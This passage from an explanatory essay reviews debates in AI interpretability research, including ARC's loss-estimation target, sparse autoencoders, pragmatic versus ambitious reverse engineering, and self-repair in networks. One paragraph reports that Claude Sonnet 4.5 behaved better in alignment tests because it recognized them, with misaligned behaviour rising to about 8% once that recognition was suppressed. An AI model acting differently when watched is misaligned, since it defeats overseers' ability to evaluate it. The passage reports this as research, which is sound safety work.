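The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, proposes a test for explanations of this type. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its loss from its mechanism. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, sets the target that this estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same computing power, without running the network on sample inputs.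 For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 samples determine the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate would have to be at least that accurate using the same computing power as those 10,000 runs.

Unlike Anthropic's figure of a quarter of prompts, this target doesn't depend on whether a reader finds an explanation satisfying. It is hard to reach even for tiny networks. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Reaching the target would not rule out rare failures, because they hardly affect the average loss. A sample of 10,000 inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion, so a method that works without samples might eventually help with these failures too.

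### Complete or task-directed explanation?

In 2024 Olah was optimistic about understanding whole networks. He wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, but that sparse autoencoders had since brought very significant progress on it. He saw five further hurdles and thought researchers could work on them in parallel, because they don't necessarily block one another. Researchers would then still have to understand the network itself. But progress on superposition may have been smaller than it seemed, because the nearly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored so well.

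Sharkey and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, reviewed the field's open problems in 2025. Shi and colleagues report that the review groups these into problems with the field's methods, problems in applying the methods to particular goals, and socio-technical questions. The limitations of sparse dictionaries belong to the first group. Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the review, has since worked on an alternative to these dictionaries, the decomposition of weights that he and colleagues published in 2026.

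But solving problems of method may not help with anything outside interpretability. Neel Nanda, who also co-wrote the review, came to this view of some of his own team's work at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why they no longer aim for near-complete reverse engineering. They spent much of their time in 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but afterwards they could not say what a lower, still imperfect error allowed anyone to do. They learned more by trying specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

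In their view, networks have some clear structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rest, which they are willing to ignore or place limits on. They don't rule out that complete reverse engineering could work with more time. The podcast host Robert Wiblin was blunter when he introduced a 2025 interview with Nanda, describing the most ambitious version of interpretability as "probably dead".

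Nanda and colleagues' main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They discovered the problem without having to explain the rest of the activations. But the direction might also have contained something related to misaligned behaviour, so subtracting it could itself have caused the increase. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but don't think it happened. To rule it out, researchers would need a fuller account of what the direction does.

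*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the larger goal. It objects to partial methods mainly because researchers who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working, and future AI systems may differ greatly from present ones. One commenter adds that using a partial signal to improve a model favors changes that hide what the signal measures.

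The post also reports progress in finding smaller circuits. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity contain about half a dozen channels and neurons. Researchers found these in networks trained from scratch to have few connections, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to ordinary models. But according to the post, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of.

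Another commenter doubts that the goal is achievable, because no person could keep all the detail of an AI system in mind. Answering even one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter used to be more hopeful about heuristic arguments, but now thinks self-repair makes them hard in practice. When a researcher removes one part of a network, self-repair is the compensation by other parts. The effects of the parts then depend on each other, so an argument that treats them as independent can go wrong even on ordinary inputs.
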